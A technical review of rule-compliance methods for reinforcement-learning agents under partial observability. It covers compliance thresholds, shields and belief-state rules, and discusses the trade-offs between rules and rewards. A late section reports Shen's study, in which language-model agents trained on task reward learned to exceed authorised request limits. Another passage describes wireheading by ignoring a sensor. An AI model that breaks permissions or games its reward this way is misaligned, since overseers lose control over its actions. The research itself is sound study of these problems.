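- Starting from any combination of a Repeat state and a steady-state internal state, the probability of ever reaching an Avoid state must be zero.

The constraint requires the probability of an Avoid state to be zero after the robot has reached a Repeat state in steady-state mode, but it does not limit how often the robot fails to get that far. A controller that settles into correct behaviour in 30 per cent of runs and does not get that far in the rest can meet the constraint, although it satisfies the formula with probability only 0.3. In another respect, the constraint is stricter than necessary, because it covers combinations that the controller may never reach. Ahmadi and colleagues call their criterion conservative for this reason and note that it can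 make a solvable problem infeasible.

The objective also does not always favour the highest satisfaction probability. Suppose one controller reaches a Repeat state after 1 step with probability 0.6 and stays there, and another does so after 20 steps with probability 0.9. With a discount factor of 0.95, the first has a value of 11.4 and the second 6.5, so the algorithm selects the first, even though it is less likely to satisfy the formula.

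Sharan's (2014) doctoral thesis, *Formal Methods for Control Synthesis in Partially Observed Environments*, had already treated these goals separately. One part maximises the satisfaction probability by adjusting the controller's parameters along a gradient. The other uses a constrained problem with a discounted reward to encourage rapid and frequent visits to a restricted set of states. Neither part, as described in the abstract, involves a minimum satisfaction probability.

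To solve the substitute problem, Ahmadi and colleagues adapt bounded policy iteration, an algorithm that improves a controller while limiting its size. It first computes the value of every pair $(s,g)$ under the current controller by solving linear equations. Then, for one internal state at a time, it searches for new probabilities $\omega$ that raise that state's value by the same amount $\epsilon$ in every environment state. Without the constraint, this search is a linear program, which computers solve quickly. The constraint multiplies unknowns together, so Ahmadi and colleagues replace each product with a new variable and add linear bounds on it, which can make the improvement smaller. When no internal state can improve any further, the algorithm adds new ones that do better from the beliefs where the controller is stuck. A user can stop at any time and keep the current controller.

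They tested this on a robot in a grid seven cells wide, with unreliable movement and a noisy estimate of its position. In one task, the robot had to reach cell 6 and stay there without ever entering cell 3. To move right safely, it first had to work out that it was at the top edge of the corridor. The controller started with purely random actions, and each improvement raised its value and its probability of reaching cell 6 within 20 steps. In the other task, the robot had to keep visiting two cells while avoiding a third. Its controller began with three internal states, and the expected frequency of the visits grew as the algorithm added more.

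The formula alone defined the objective in both tasks. The robot had no separate task reward to gain by breaking the rule, so the experiments provide little evidence about the trade-off that a compliance threshold is supposed to settle.

### A threshold with hidden states

*Optimal control of partially observable Markov decision processes* (2022) maximises reward in a POMDP while requiring a minimum probability of satisfying a temporal logic formula. According to its abstract, it is the first work to do so. Kalagarla and colleagues extended this work to approximate solvers, additional reward constraints and teams of agents.

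They write their formulas in LTLf and work on the product of the POMDP and the automaton, with a separate reward of 1 for ending in an accepting state. Policies may be mixed, which means the agent draws one deterministic policy at random from a finite list before the episode begins and follows it to the end, as the courier does with its coin.

The user chooses an upper limit $B$ for the multiplier, a learning rate $\eta$ and a number of rounds $K$. In round $k$, a standard POMDP solver finds the best policy for task reward plus $\lambda_k$ times satisfaction. Simulations estimate its satisfaction probability $\hat p_k$. With only the formula as a constraint, the multiplier then changes to

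$$\lambda_{k+1}=\frac{B\,\lambda_k\,e^{-\eta(\hat p_k-p_{\min})}}{B+\lambda_k\big(e^{-\eta(\hat p_k-p_{\min})}-1\big)}.$$

If the policy complied more often than required, the exponential is below 1 and the multiplier falls. If it complied too rarely, the multiplier rises, but never above $B$. After $K$ rounds, the algorithm returns a mixture that gives each of the $K$ policies equal probability.

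For the courier, take $B=50$, $\eta=2$ and $K=100$, which are also settings from one of their experiments, and start with a multiplier of 25:

| Round | Multiplier | Best route | Satisfaction probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0 | long | 1 |
| 2 | 22.5 | long | 1 |
| 3 | 20.1 | long | 1 |
| 4 | 17.7 | short | 0.8 |
| 5 | 20.1 | long | 1 |
| 6 | 17.7 | short | 0.8 |

From then on the multiplier alternates between 20.1 and 17.7. After 100 rounds, the mixture contains the long route 51 times and the short route 49 times. It complies with probability 0.902 and earns 7.96, which is very close to the optimum.

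The guarantee is much looser. Let $J^*$ be the best reward that the threshold allows and $J_{\max}$ the best reward without any constraint. If the solver and the estimates are exact and the formula is the only constraint, the returned mixture $\bar\mu$ satisfies

$$J(\bar\mu)\ge J^*-2B\sqrt{\tfrac{2\log 3}{K}},\qquad \Pr(\bar\mu\models\varphi)\ge p_{\min}-\frac{J_{\max}-J^*}{B}-2\sqrt{\tfrac{2\log 3}{K}}.$$

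With the courier's numbers, the second bound guarantees a satisfaction probability of only 0.56, and the first bound is below zero. To guarantee 0.89, one could set $B=400$ and run about 350,000 rounds, each of which requires solving a POMDP. Even then, the guaranteed reward would be 6, which the long route earns without violations. The theorem also requires a learning rate of about 0.0015 for $B=50$ and $K=100$. The experiment used a rate of 2, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

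A user can estimate the mixture's satisfaction probability by averaging the algorithm's measurements of every policy in the mixture. The user can also see from this when no policy can meet the threshold, in which case the bounds are trivially true and therefore useless.

Errors in the solver and the estimates loosen the bounds further. The remaining conditions are finitely many states, actions and observations, episodes of finite expected length, and a known model. The known model is the most demanding condition, because it includes how often the sensor is wrong in each state. The experiments used SARSOP as the solver, which failed on the larger grids in Liu and colleagues' tests and here has to solve a new problem in every round.

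Kalagarla and colleagues tested the algorithm on five small grid problems:

| Task | Required probability | Achieved probability |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal and avoid two cells, with a noisy position | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Reach $a$ or $b$, and after $b$ visit $c$ before $d$ | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Reach a goal and avoid an object in an unknown place | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Visit two places in an order the agent must find out | 0.90 | 0.87 |
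| Two agents in one-way lanes, without collisions | 0.70 | 0.72 |

They write that the satisfaction probability generally exceeds the threshold and occasionally falls short by a small margin. In this table it falls short in three of five tasks, by up to four percentage points. A user who needs a probability of 0.9 should therefore set the threshold somewhat higher. Raising $B$ also increases this probability. In further runs of the second task with a threshold of 0.9, raising $B$ from 5 to 500 increased the satisfaction probability from 0.89 to 0.92 and reduced the reward from 0.95 to 0.92.

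In the same runs, with $B=50$, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 and then to 0.9 lowered the reward from 1.31 to 1.12 and then to 0.94. The agent could earn more by going to $b$ and staying there, which violates the formula because it never visits $c$. At a threshold of 0.8, it usually went to $a$ and occasionally to $b$, so that it violated the formula as often as the threshold allowed.

In the third task, the object was in one of the two corners where the agent could collect the most reward. The better corner gave a reward of 4 per step and the poorer one gave 2. When the agent was next to the object, it received a warning with probability 0.9 if the object was in the poorer corner, but only 0.1 if it was in the better one. The agent therefore usually went past the poorer corner first, without entering it, to find out whether the object was there. After visiting the goal, it went to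 the better corner if the object did not seem to be there, and otherwise to the poorer one. Nobody had programmed this detour, which helped because the information let the agent collect more reward within the same threshold.

In rare cases, however, the agent ignored the rule and just maximised its reward. Kalagarla and colleagues trace this to the multiplier. It kept falling as long as the policies complied, until it was so low that the next policy broke the rule and earned much more. The multiplier then jumped back up and the cycle repeated. The mixture includes policies from both phases, and an agent that draws one that breaks the rule follows it for the whole episode. They also show how to reduce the mixture to at most three policies, but this does not necessarily remove the problem. Any mixture that earns the courier more than 6 has to include the short route, which misses the threshold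 on its own.

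## Ruling out non-compliant choices

A courier with a threshold of 0.9 breaks the rule on one trip in ten because it gets more reward that way. The fourth approach prevents this. A designer identifies and removes the actions that could lead to a violation, and the agent maximises task reward with the remaining actions. In the courier example, this removes the short route, so the courier takes the long one and gets a reward of 6. It would take the long route even if the short one had a reward of 10,000, because this approach does not weigh reward against violations.

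### Shields

A shield is a filter that removes unsafe actions from the agent's options at each step. For a safety formula such as "always not hazard", a designer can compute it from the product of the environment and the automaton. The bad states are those where the automaton is in "violated". The computation has three steps:

1. Start with the set $W$ of all states that are not bad.
2. Remove every state in which each available action has some chance of leading out of $W$.
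3. Repeat step 2 until no more states drop out.

An agent in one of the remaining states can avoid a violation forever. In state $s$, the shield allows the actions

$$\{a : T(s,a,s')=0\ \text{ for every } s'\notin W\}.$$

The repetition matters because some states are harmless in themselves but have no safe way out. Suppose a street has three cells and ends at a canal, and the third cell is so icy that a move in either direction may slide the courier into the water. The third cell is not a bad state, but step 2 removes it. The shield then blocks the move from the second cell to the third and allows the move back to the first. A filter that only checked for water in the next cell would let the courier walk onto the ice.

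Any learning algorithm can choose among the actions a shield allows, even one that starts by acting at random. The shield therefore also applies during training, when an agent that learns from penalties has to commit violations to discover them. Computing the shield does not require the rewards or the exact transition probabilities, only which transitions have zero probability.

Building a shield still requires knowing which transitions are possible. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deals with fully observed environments whose transition probabilities are unknown. The method samples transitions from a simulator and learns a robust MDP, which has a set of candidate transition probabilities in place of single numbers. It then builds the shield on this model and trains the agent with the shield active. Separate experiments cover the case where the designer knows which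 transitions are possible and the case where the method has to learn them too.

### Sets of possible states

When states are hidden, the agent can't check whether its own state is in $W$, and checking that every state it might be in belongs to $W$ is not enough. Suppose a courier is at one of two junctions that look the same. Only a left turn is safe at one, and only a right turn at the other. Both junctions are in $W$, because a courier that knew which one it was at could turn the safe way. Without that knowledge, the courier has no action that is safe at both junctions, so the shield has to keep it from getting into this situation.

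Carr, Jansen and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, therefore compute the shield over belief supports. The support $B$ of a belief is the set of states to which it gives a probability above zero. After action $a$ and observation $o$, the new support is

$$B'=\{s' : O(s',a,o)>0\ \text{ and }\ T(s,a,s')>0\ \text{ for some } s\in B\}.$$

These specifications require the agent to avoid some states with certainty and reach others with probability 1. A belief's support is the set of states to which it gives non-zero probability. A support is "winning" if some policy meets both requirements from there, and the shield allows an action only if every support that could follow is winning. Two beliefs with the same support are either both winning or both not, because any risk, however small, violates a requirement of certainty. The shield can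 therefore use finitely many supports instead of uncountably many beliefs, although 40 states already have more than a trillion non-empty subsets.

A shield can block actions but cannot make the agent move toward its goal, so a courier could avoid every hazard by never leaving the depot. Carr and colleagues therefore also block moves into dead ends, from which the agent could no longer be sure of reaching the goal. They show that an agent that keeps trying every allowed action then reaches the goal with probability 1, though there is no upper limit on how long it takes.

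For the full guarantee, the designer needs a partial model that lists exactly which transitions can occur, but not their probabilities. If the specification only names states to avoid, the list may include transitions that never occur, which can only make the shield more cautious, but it must not omit any that do. Carr and colleagues state this condition backwards in the sentence that introduces the theorem, but their formal definition is correct.

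Because the shield ignores probabilities, it can be too cautious when sensors are noisy. Suppose the courier has a detector that is right 90 per cent of the time. The detector can stay silent even when there is a hazard, so the hazard stays in the support after any number of silent readings and the shield never opens the short route. Only an observation that rules a state out completely can shrink the support. Evade, one of Carr and colleagues' test problems, provides such an observation. The agent has to reach a door without being caught by a faster robot, and it can scan the whole grid instead of moving. In one run, the shield blocked moves to the south and east, and the agent scanned, which can narrow down where the robot might be.

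### Training with a shield

Carr and colleagues tested shields on six grid problems with hidden states, using five deep learning algorithms. Computing each shield took at most a few minutes. The main results are for REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, trained for 5,000 episodes of at most 100 steps. An agent could commit at most one violation per episode. The table shows the averages over the six problems.

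| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed suddenly after 1,000 episodes | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield phased out after 1,000 episodes | 27 | 5 |

The zeros follow from the theorem, since the designers had a correct list of transitions. The last two rows are more informative. An agent trained behind a shield has never experienced what the shield prevents, so it does badly when the shield suddenly disappears. Gradually lowering the probability of applying the shield from 1 to 0 removed most of the violations, but not all.

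The shield also often helped the agent earn more reward. In a problem called Obstacle, an agent that moved at random crashed after about 12 steps on average. With the shield it could not crash, and it reached the goal after about 47 steps. In a problem called Avoid, the unshielded agent learned to stay in a corner out of the other robots' reach and collected −100, where the best policy would have collected 991. These environments give rewards so rarely that an agent may never find them if most of its episodes end in a crash. In Evade the shield made little difference to reward, because collisions were very unlikely even when the unshielded agent took risks.

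Carr and colleagues also gave unshielded agents the belief support as an extra input. This sped up learning in some problems but did not make the agents safe, since an agent can know which states it might be in without knowing which actions can go wrong.

### Shields in parts

The number of supports limits how large an environment a shield can cover. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) divides the environment into parts, such as the four quadrants of a grid, and computes a shield for each. Each part also includes the states just across its border, which the computation treats as places where the agent stops. As it moves, the agent tracks the possible states in every part and may take only actions that all the shields allow.

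They prove that no permitted sequence of actions enters a state to avoid, provided that the parts together cover every state and every possible starting point. They do not prove that a permitted action always exists. A shield for one quadrant treats the cell across the border as safe even if every move from there is dangerous, so a courier that crossed over would have all its actions blocked. For specifications that include a goal, they compute each shield from all the states through which the agent might enter, so the shield must permit a way to continue from each of those states.

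Some of the computing times, with a limit of 100,000 seconds, are as follows:

| Problem | States in total | Time for one shield | States per part | Time for all parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle, 10 × 10 | 101 | 598 s | 50 | 55 s |
| Obstacle, 20 × 20 | 401 | over the limit | 145 | 1,605 s |
| Refuel, largest version | 4,609 | over the limit | 1,235 | 860 s |
| Intercept, medium version | 9,690 | 1,861 s | 4,705 | 450 s |
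| Intercept, largest version | 49,235 | over the limit | 10,032 | 4,601 s |

The abstract claims safety in environments "two orders of magnitude larger" than before, but the listed sizes do not support this. The largest environment for which a single shield succeeded had 10,368 states, and the largest listed for the new method had 49,235, about five times as many. One larger environment has no listed size because its computation ran out of time.

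Agents with the divided shields also committed no violations. During training they succeeded in 75 per cent of runs, compared with 90 per cent for agents with a single shield and 25 per cent for agents with none. After training, both kinds of shielded agent reached 95 per cent. The violation counts for unshielded agents are probably not new measurements, because they are identical to those from 2023 even though the earlier figures were averages over six problems and the new paper uses four.

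Carr and colleagues warn that a shielded agent may violate the specification if the partial model has a different set of transitions from the real environment.

### An objection to rewards and thresholds

Bramblett and Srivastava also want to keep compliance out of the reward in *Belief-State Query Policies for User-Aligned POMDPs*, the final version of their 2024 preprint. They observe that many LTL methods, including those of Toro Icarte and colleagues, compute rewards from the complete state, which is unavailable when part of it is hidden from the agent. Among methods that handle hidden states, they cite those of Liu and colleagues and Tuli and colleagues as examples of rewarding compliance, and that of Ahmadi and colleagues as an example of setting a compliance threshold. They object that both approaches require the user to calibrate the rewards for following the rules against those for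 completing the task, which makes it difficult to ensure that the agent does what the user wants.

They add that a designer who bases rewards on the agent's belief risks "wireheading", where the agent increases its reward without achieving what the reward was meant to represent. Suppose the courier earns a bonus whenever its belief in a hazard is below 0.25. With the 90 per cent detector, an alarm would raise that belief from 0.2 to 0.69, and the courier would lose its bonus. If it leaves the detector off, its belief stays at 0.2 and it is certain to earn the bonus.

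The complaint about calibration applies to Tuli and colleagues' agent, which also collects points from a game. It applies less well to the other two examples, because neither has a separate task reward to calibrate against. Kalagarla and colleagues' method, which Bramblett and Srivastava do not discuss, does have a separate task reward, but its user only picks a probability. The rest of the objection, that neither approach guarantees compliance on every run, is correct, and for a threshold below 1 this is intended.

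### Rules about beliefs

They instead have the user write the policy as a list of rules about the agent's belief, with some numbers left unspecified. The environment is a POMDP with goal states, where each step before the goal incurs a penalty of 1 and the episode ends after $H$ steps, so nobody has to design a reward. A belief-state query checks whether the probability of some fact about the current state, given the belief, is above or below a parameter $\Theta$. A rule pairs one or more such queries with an action, and the agent follows the first rule that applies.

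Their main example is a robot on a spaceship that has lost its connection to the ship. The robot, the ship, both or neither may be broken. Every repair risks causing new faults, and the user would rather take that risk with the robot than with the ship. The rules are:

1. If $\Pr(\text{robot broken})>\Theta_1$, go and repair the robot.
2. Otherwise, if $\Pr(\text{ship broken})>\Theta_2$, go and repair the ship.
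3. Otherwise, wait.

The user has said only that the probability should be "high", so the algorithm has to choose $\Theta_1$ and $\Theta_2$ to minimise the robot's average time to reach the right repair station. The robot follows the rules whatever values the algorithm chooses, so a user could stop the optimisation at any time and still have a policy that is compliant in this sense.

### Why only finitely many values matter

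There are infinitely many pairs $(\Theta_1,\Theta_2)$, but most of them lead to the same behaviour as their neighbours. The robot receives a reading at each step that says whether it is broken, and the reading is correct with probability $p$. If it starts with belief 0.5 and has had $d$ more readings of "broken" than of "not broken", its belief is

$$\Pr(\text{robot broken})=\frac{p^d}{p^d+(1-p)^d}.$$

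For $p=0.6$, this is 0.5 when $d=0$, 0.6 when $d=1$, 0.692 when $d=2$ and 0.771 when $d=3$. The belief is never between 0.6 and 0.692, so setting $\Theta_1$ to 0.61 or to 0.69 gives the same rule, which is to repair the robot once "broken" is ahead by two readings, and the same expected cost. The expected cost changes only when $\Theta_1$ crosses a value the belief can take, and there are finitely many such values in a finite number of steps.

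Bramblett and Srivastava prove this for any list of rules of this kind. They draw a tree of everything that could happen in $H$ steps, with a branch for each rule that might apply and each observation that might follow. A setting of the parameters determines which end points the agent can reach, and they call this set a braid. Two settings with the same braid produce the same behaviour and so have the same expected cost. The tree is finite, so there are finitely many braids, and these divide the parameter space into regions of constant expected cost. Some branches can be discarded at once because no single parameter setting allows them. For example, no single value of $\Theta_1$ makes the robot repair itself at a belief of 0.5 but not at 0.6. In the spaceship problem with two steps, discarding such branches removes a third of the end points.

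The regions make the problem finite, but it is still hard to solve because the number of regions can grow exponentially with $H$ and the cost has several local minima. For one version of the problem, Bramblett and Srivastava evaluated 251,001 pairs of parameters and found one low-cost area where $\Theta_1$ is low and another where $\Theta_1$ is high and $\Theta_2$ is low. An algorithm that only takes small steps downhill can get stuck in the worse of two such areas. It also often has no slope to follow, because the cost is flat within each region.

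### Partition Refinement Search

Their algorithm, Partition Refinement Search (PRS), finds the regions while it is estimating their costs. It begins with the whole parameter space as one region and repeats these steps until time runs out:

1. Pick a region, usually one that looks cheap but sometimes another.
2. Draw parameter values at random from it and simulate one run.
3. Work out which other parameter values would have led to the same choices at every step of that run.
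4. Split the region into the part that contains those values and the part that does not, and record the cost of the run for the first part.

For example, suppose the algorithm draws $\Theta_1=0.65$, and the simulated robot waits until it has two readings of "broken", then sets off to repair itself. With $p=0.6$, any $\Theta_1$ from 0.6 up to 0.692 would have led to the same choices, so one simulation provides information about the whole interval. As the number of samples goes to infinity, the probability that the algorithm returns the best region goes to 1. This is weaker than a PAC guarantee, because the user can't use it to decide when to stop sampling.

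Bramblett and Srivastava tested PRS on four problems. In Lane Merger, a car must change lanes without hitting another car whose position and speed are hidden. In Graph Rock Sample, a rover breaks down if it samples a bad rock. In Store Visit, adapted from Liu and colleagues' street maps, a robot that is unsure of its location must visit a bank and then a store while avoiding unsafe places. The fourth problem is the spaceship. The comparison below is between PRS and policies that follow the same rules but use random parameters. A failed run counts as taking the full number of steps, which is 12 for the spaceship and 100 for the others.

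| Problem | PRS: cost | PRS: goal reached | Random: cost | Random: goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane Merger | 4.4 | 99.6% | 22.1 | 86.9% |
| Graph Rock Sample | 18.2 | 96.0% | 60.9 | 41.3% |
| Spaceship Repair | 8.5 | 49.8% | 10.0 | 48.1% |
| Store Visit | 19.8 | 95.6% | 56.6 | 49.8% |

The preprint reported goal rates above 95 per cent on the same three problems and 72 per cent on the spaceship problem. In the spaceship problem, the goal cannot be reached a quarter of the time because nothing is broken. For the final version, Bramblett and Srivastava cut this problem from 100 steps to 12, and its goal rate fell to about half.

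The preprint's only baseline was random parameters. The final version adds two general-purpose optimisers, Nelder-Mead and Particle Swarm, which search for parameters of the same rules. Bramblett and Srivastava write that PRS always found the lowest-cost policy, but in their table Particle Swarm has a slightly lower cost on Store Visit, 18.95 against 19.81, a difference well within the variation between runs.

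They also added two POMDP solvers that were not given the user's rules. SARSOP found no policy. The other, DESPOT, could not run on Lane Merger and reached the goal in only 0.5 per cent of runs on Graph Rock Sample. On the other two problems, its costs were lower than those of PRS, by 20 per cent on the spaceship and 13 per cent on Store Visit, but its behaviour was consistent with the rules in only 7.3 per cent of runs on the spaceship and in none on Store Visit. Because DESPOT never received the rules, these results show that following the rules raised costs, not that a reward for following them would have failed. Neither version of the paper compares the method with an agent that earns rewards for satisfying an LTL formula or has to meet a compliance threshold, so the objection to those methods rests on argument alone.

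### What following the rules ensures

The method guarantees that the agent always takes the action the rules prescribe for its current belief. But the algorithm also chooses the rules' parameters, so this guarantee may be weaker than the user had in mind, as in the spaceship experiment. The ship's repair station was 5 steps away and the robot's was 7. If failed runs cost 12, a success rate of 49.8 per cent and an average cost of 8.52 imply that successful runs took 5.0 steps on average. In practically all of them, the robot must therefore have gone straight to the ship's station without waiting for evidence. This behaviour requires $\Theta_1$ to be so high that the first rule almost never applies, and $\Theta_2$ to be low enough for the second to apply from the start. The policy still counts as fully compliant, although the user had wanted the robot to consider itself first and to repair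 the ship only if a fault there was highly likely.

Bramblett and Srivastava explain that with so few steps, the best strategy is to choose a station and go there regardless of the observations. In an appendix, they describe a similar problem with the rover. If the goal required no rocks but the user still wanted some, the algorithm would set the parameters so that no rock was worth sampling, and the rover would drive straight to the exit. They call for methods to detect such conflicts between the rules and the goal. A user could also restrict the range of each parameter, such as by requiring $\Theta_2$ to be at least 0.8, but would then have to choose a number, as with a compliance threshold.

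Even with sensible parameters, the rules constrain what the agent does given its belief, and that belief can be wrong. Suppose the courier uses its 90 per cent detector and follows the rule "if the probability of a hazard exceeds 0.1, take the long route; otherwise, take the short one". When the detector is silent, which happens on 74 per cent of trips, the courier's belief that there is a hazard falls from 0.2 to 0.027, so it takes the short route. It earns 8.96 on average, against 6 with a shield, but crosses a hazard on 2 per cent of trips even though it always obeys its rule. This policy satisfies the courier's original LTL formula with probability 0.98.

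The figure of 0.98 in turn depends on the model of the detector. If the detector actually misses half of all hazards, the courier still computes a belief of 0.027 after each silent reading and still takes the short route. It then crosses a hazard on 10 per cent of trips, while its record of rule-following remains perfect. A shield built from the same wrong figures would have kept the courier safe, because it relies only on the fact that the detector can miss a hazard. Belief-state queries let the agent use imperfect evidence, but they require correct probabilities, whereas a shield needs only a correct list of what is possible.

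The method also needs a user who can write the rules. Bramblett and Srivastava describe it as accessible to non-experts, but they did not test it with users. In plain English, the Store Visit rules take five sentences. The formal version has separate rules for moving in each of four directions towards each store and each bank, with conditions on the probability that the robot is on the correct side of the building and that the next cell is safe. The list must assign exactly one action to every possible belief, so the algorithm can compensate for a clumsy rule only by adjusting its parameters, whereas a shield lets the agent choose among all the safe actions.

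Finally, the queries concern the current state, while LTL formulas concern whole sequences of states. The rules can require the robot to visit a bank before the store only because the state includes whether it has already visited one. For a general LTL formula, a designer could add the automaton's state to the hidden state and write rules about the probability that the automaton is in its "violated" state. Bramblett and Srivastava suggest a related extension for future work, in which the policy has a finite memory for requirements that extend over time.

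## How much reward a violation is worth

With a reward for compliance, the courier can break the rule whenever the extra reward for doing so is large enough. A shield prevents this however large the extra reward is. A designer choosing between the two has to decide whether an agent may trade compliance for reward and, if so, at what rate.

### Compliance weights and the scale of rewards

The courier takes the long route only if the compliance weight $w$ exceeds 20, which is the 4 units of task reward it gives up divided by the 0.2 it gains in satisfaction probability.

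Suppose the delivery company multiplies all task rewards by ten. The short route is now worth $100+0.8w$ and the long route $60+w$, so the weight at which the courier switches routes rises to 200. A courier with a weight of 30 used to take the long route and now takes the short one, although the streets, the hazard and the rule haven't changed. Whether a weight is strict or lenient therefore depends on the scale of the task rewards.

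The critical weight also depends on the risk. If the short route had a hazard on every trip, any weight above 4 would be enough. If it had one on 1 per cent of trips, the weight would have to exceed 400. This makes sense if the weight measures the harm a violation does. A designer who thinks a crossing does 50 units of harm should want the courier to accept a 1 per cent risk (an expected harm of 0.5) for a gain of 4, and to refuse a 20 per cent risk (an expected harm of 10). But a designer who only wants the courier to comply has no such figure in mind. To be sure of choosing a large enough weight, they would need to know the rewards and risks of the available policies in advance, which is what the agent is supposed to learn.

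### The Pareto frontier

A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy does better on one objective without doing worse on another. The Pareto frontier is the set of combinations of reward and satisfaction probability that these policies achieve. The courier's frontier is a straight line from the short route (reward 10, probability 0.8) to the long route (reward 6, probability 1). The points in between belong to couriers who choose their route at random. Weights, thresholds and strict priority (compliance first, reward only as a tie-breaker) pick different points on this line:

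| What the designer sets | Courier's choice | Reward | Satisfaction probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight below 20 | short | 10 | 0.8 |
| Weight of exactly 20 | either route or any mixture | 6 to 10 | 0.8 to 1 |
| Weight above 20 | long | 6 | 1 |
| Threshold of 0.9 | each route half the time | 8 | 0.9 |
| Strict priority for the rule | long | 6 | 1 |

Only the threshold singles out the even mixture, because at a weight of 20 all the mixtures tie.

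A policy can also be Pareto-optimal without being the best choice for any weight $w$. Suppose the courier must always take the same route, and there is a middle route with a reward of 7 and a hazard on 10 per cent of trips. This route is Pareto-optimal because neither of the others beats it on both reward and satisfaction probability. But it scores higher than the short route only if $w$ is above 30, and higher than the long route only if $w$ is below 10, so no weight selects it. Requiring a satisfaction probability of at least 0.9 does select it. If the courier may choose routes at random, the middle route is no longer Pareto-optimal, because taking the short and long routes with equal probability earns an average reward of 8 with the same satisfaction probability.

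### Penalties for language-model agents

Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, studies the same exchange in language-model agents, which act by calling software tools. Shen doesn't use LTL. Instead, a program checks the history of each run for violations, such as making more external requests than the user has authorised. In every "conflict" task, the agent can finish the job without a violation, but some run with a violation earns more task reward than any compliant run. Let $V_s^*$ be the reward of the best violating run and $V_c^*$ that of the best compliant run. If each violating run incurs a penalty $\lambda$, the best compliant run comes out ahead exactly when

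$$\lambda>V_s^*-V_c^*.$$

This is the courier's condition when the hazard is always present. It compares single runs, so it suits tasks where the agent controls whether it breaks the rule. It would mislead the courier's designer, because on a day without a hazard the short route is a compliant run with a reward of 10. The best violating run and the best compliant run therefore earn the same reward, yet the designer needs a weight above 20.

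Shen trained a model with 4 billion parameters, either on task reward alone or on task reward minus 1 for any run with a violation. The instructions stated the requirements in both cases. One task was to complete computing jobs with a limited allowance of external requests. These are the results from 48 attempts per model and allowance:

| | Before training | Task reward only | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
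| Runs with a violation | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Runs where a violation earned more than any compliant run could | 12.5% | 70.8% | 0% |
| Work done with the limited allowance (1 = all of it) | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Work done with a larger allowance | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

Training on task reward alone made the agent better at its job, but under the limited allowance some of the extra work came from requests it had no permission to make. The penalised agent gave up that work but used the additional requests once the user allowed them, so it had learned to respect the limit rather than just to make few requests.

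In another experiment, only 25 per cent of the training tasks were conflict tasks, and the rest allowed the agent enough resources. The agent still learned to break the rule, but more slowly. Early in training, it committed profitable violations in 18.8 per cent of attempts on the request task, compared with 81.3 per cent for an agent trained only on conflict tasks. After 128 training updates, its rate was 97.9 per cent, or 47 of 48 attempts.

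Shen also tested whether the penalty's effect carried over to other kinds of work. The agents had trained on resource limits, and the new tasks required them to publish a piece of work with up-to-date evidence and approval while its owner kept changing the rules. On 32 unseen tasks, the agent trained on task reward alone completed the job without a violation in 53.1 per cent of attempts, compared with 89.1 per cent for the penalised agent. The untrained model managed 67.2 per cent, so part of the difference arises because training on task reward alone made the model worse at these tasks. When Shen combined changing evidence rules with changing permissions, the agent trained on task reward alone succeeded in 45.3 per cent of attempts and the penalised agent in 56.3 per cent. Violations that earned reward fell only from 20 to 17 in 64 attempts.

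A penalty of 1 was probably large enough to make compliance optimal. In a release task for which Shen gives both figures, a violating run earned only 0.04 more than the best compliant run (0.91 against 0.87). The agents still broke rules because the inequality describes the best possible policy, which training may not find. The penalty had much less effect when it was introduced late. Agents that had already learned to violate the rules still did so in 31 to 35 of 48 attempts after training with the penalty, against 43 to 46 for agents that continued training without it. Shen tried only one penalty size and one model size, so the experiments don't show how compliance changes with the size of the penalty.

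A penalty can also sharply reduce task completion without producing much compliance. In one *NormGym* (2026) experiment, two learning agents earned 10 for each advance towards a goal and lost 20 for breaking an unstated norm and 5 for each collision. Without the penalties, they completed the task in 100 and 98.3 per cent of runs, but completed it while following the norm in only 6.7 and 8.7 per cent. With the penalties, task completion fell to 10.7 and 16 per cent, while completion that followed the norm rose only to 8 and 12.7 per cent. The agents may have avoided the penalties by standing still. Shen's agents had an easier start because they could read the rules and often followed them before training.

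### Ranking rules instead of pricing them

Researchers who study norms (obligations, prohibitions and permissions) have tried to do without hand-picked weights. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) treats avoiding violations as a separate objective and reports that the method works whatever the size of the punishment. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) explains that agents in this line of work learn two estimates for each action, $Q_V$ for violations, where $-n$ means $n$ expected violations, and $Q_R$ for reward. The agent keeps only the actions with the highest $Q_V$, then picks the one among them with the highest $Q_R$. For the courier, $Q_V$ is $-0.2$ for the short route and 0 for the long one. If the designer makes the punishment ten times as large, $Q_V$ for the short route becomes $-2$, and the courier still takes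 the long route because 0 is still higher.

The reward then only breaks ties. Learned estimates are rarely exactly equal, so a small error in $Q_V$ could make the agent reject an action that is just as compliant and has a much higher reward.

Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, adapted the restraining bolt to make agents comply with norms. De Giacomo and colleagues' original bolt rewards an agent for satisfying an LTLf formula. The normative version punishes the agent when a formula describing a violation becomes true. An agent rewarded for complying with a conditional norm, such as "if a customer complains, apologise", may prolong the episode to keep collecting the reward, since it complies as long as nobody complains.

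In the sequel, *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025), they point out that a designer had to find these punishments by trial and error, which made it hard to put one norm above another. In the new version, the user ranks the norms and an algorithm computes the punishments. The agent's reward at each step is

$$R'=R-\sum_{i=1}^{N}r_i\,v_i,$$

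where $v_i$ is 1 if the step violates norm $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $r_i$ is the punishment. The algorithm first computes the convex hull, which is the set of policies that are optimal for at least one choice of weights. From these it takes the policy that has the fewest violations of the top norm, then of the second norm, and so on, with task reward last. Finally, it solves a linear program for the smallest punishments that make this policy optimal. A designer thus gets strict priority from an ordinary weighted sum, and any policy that is optimal for the computed punishments respects the ranking.

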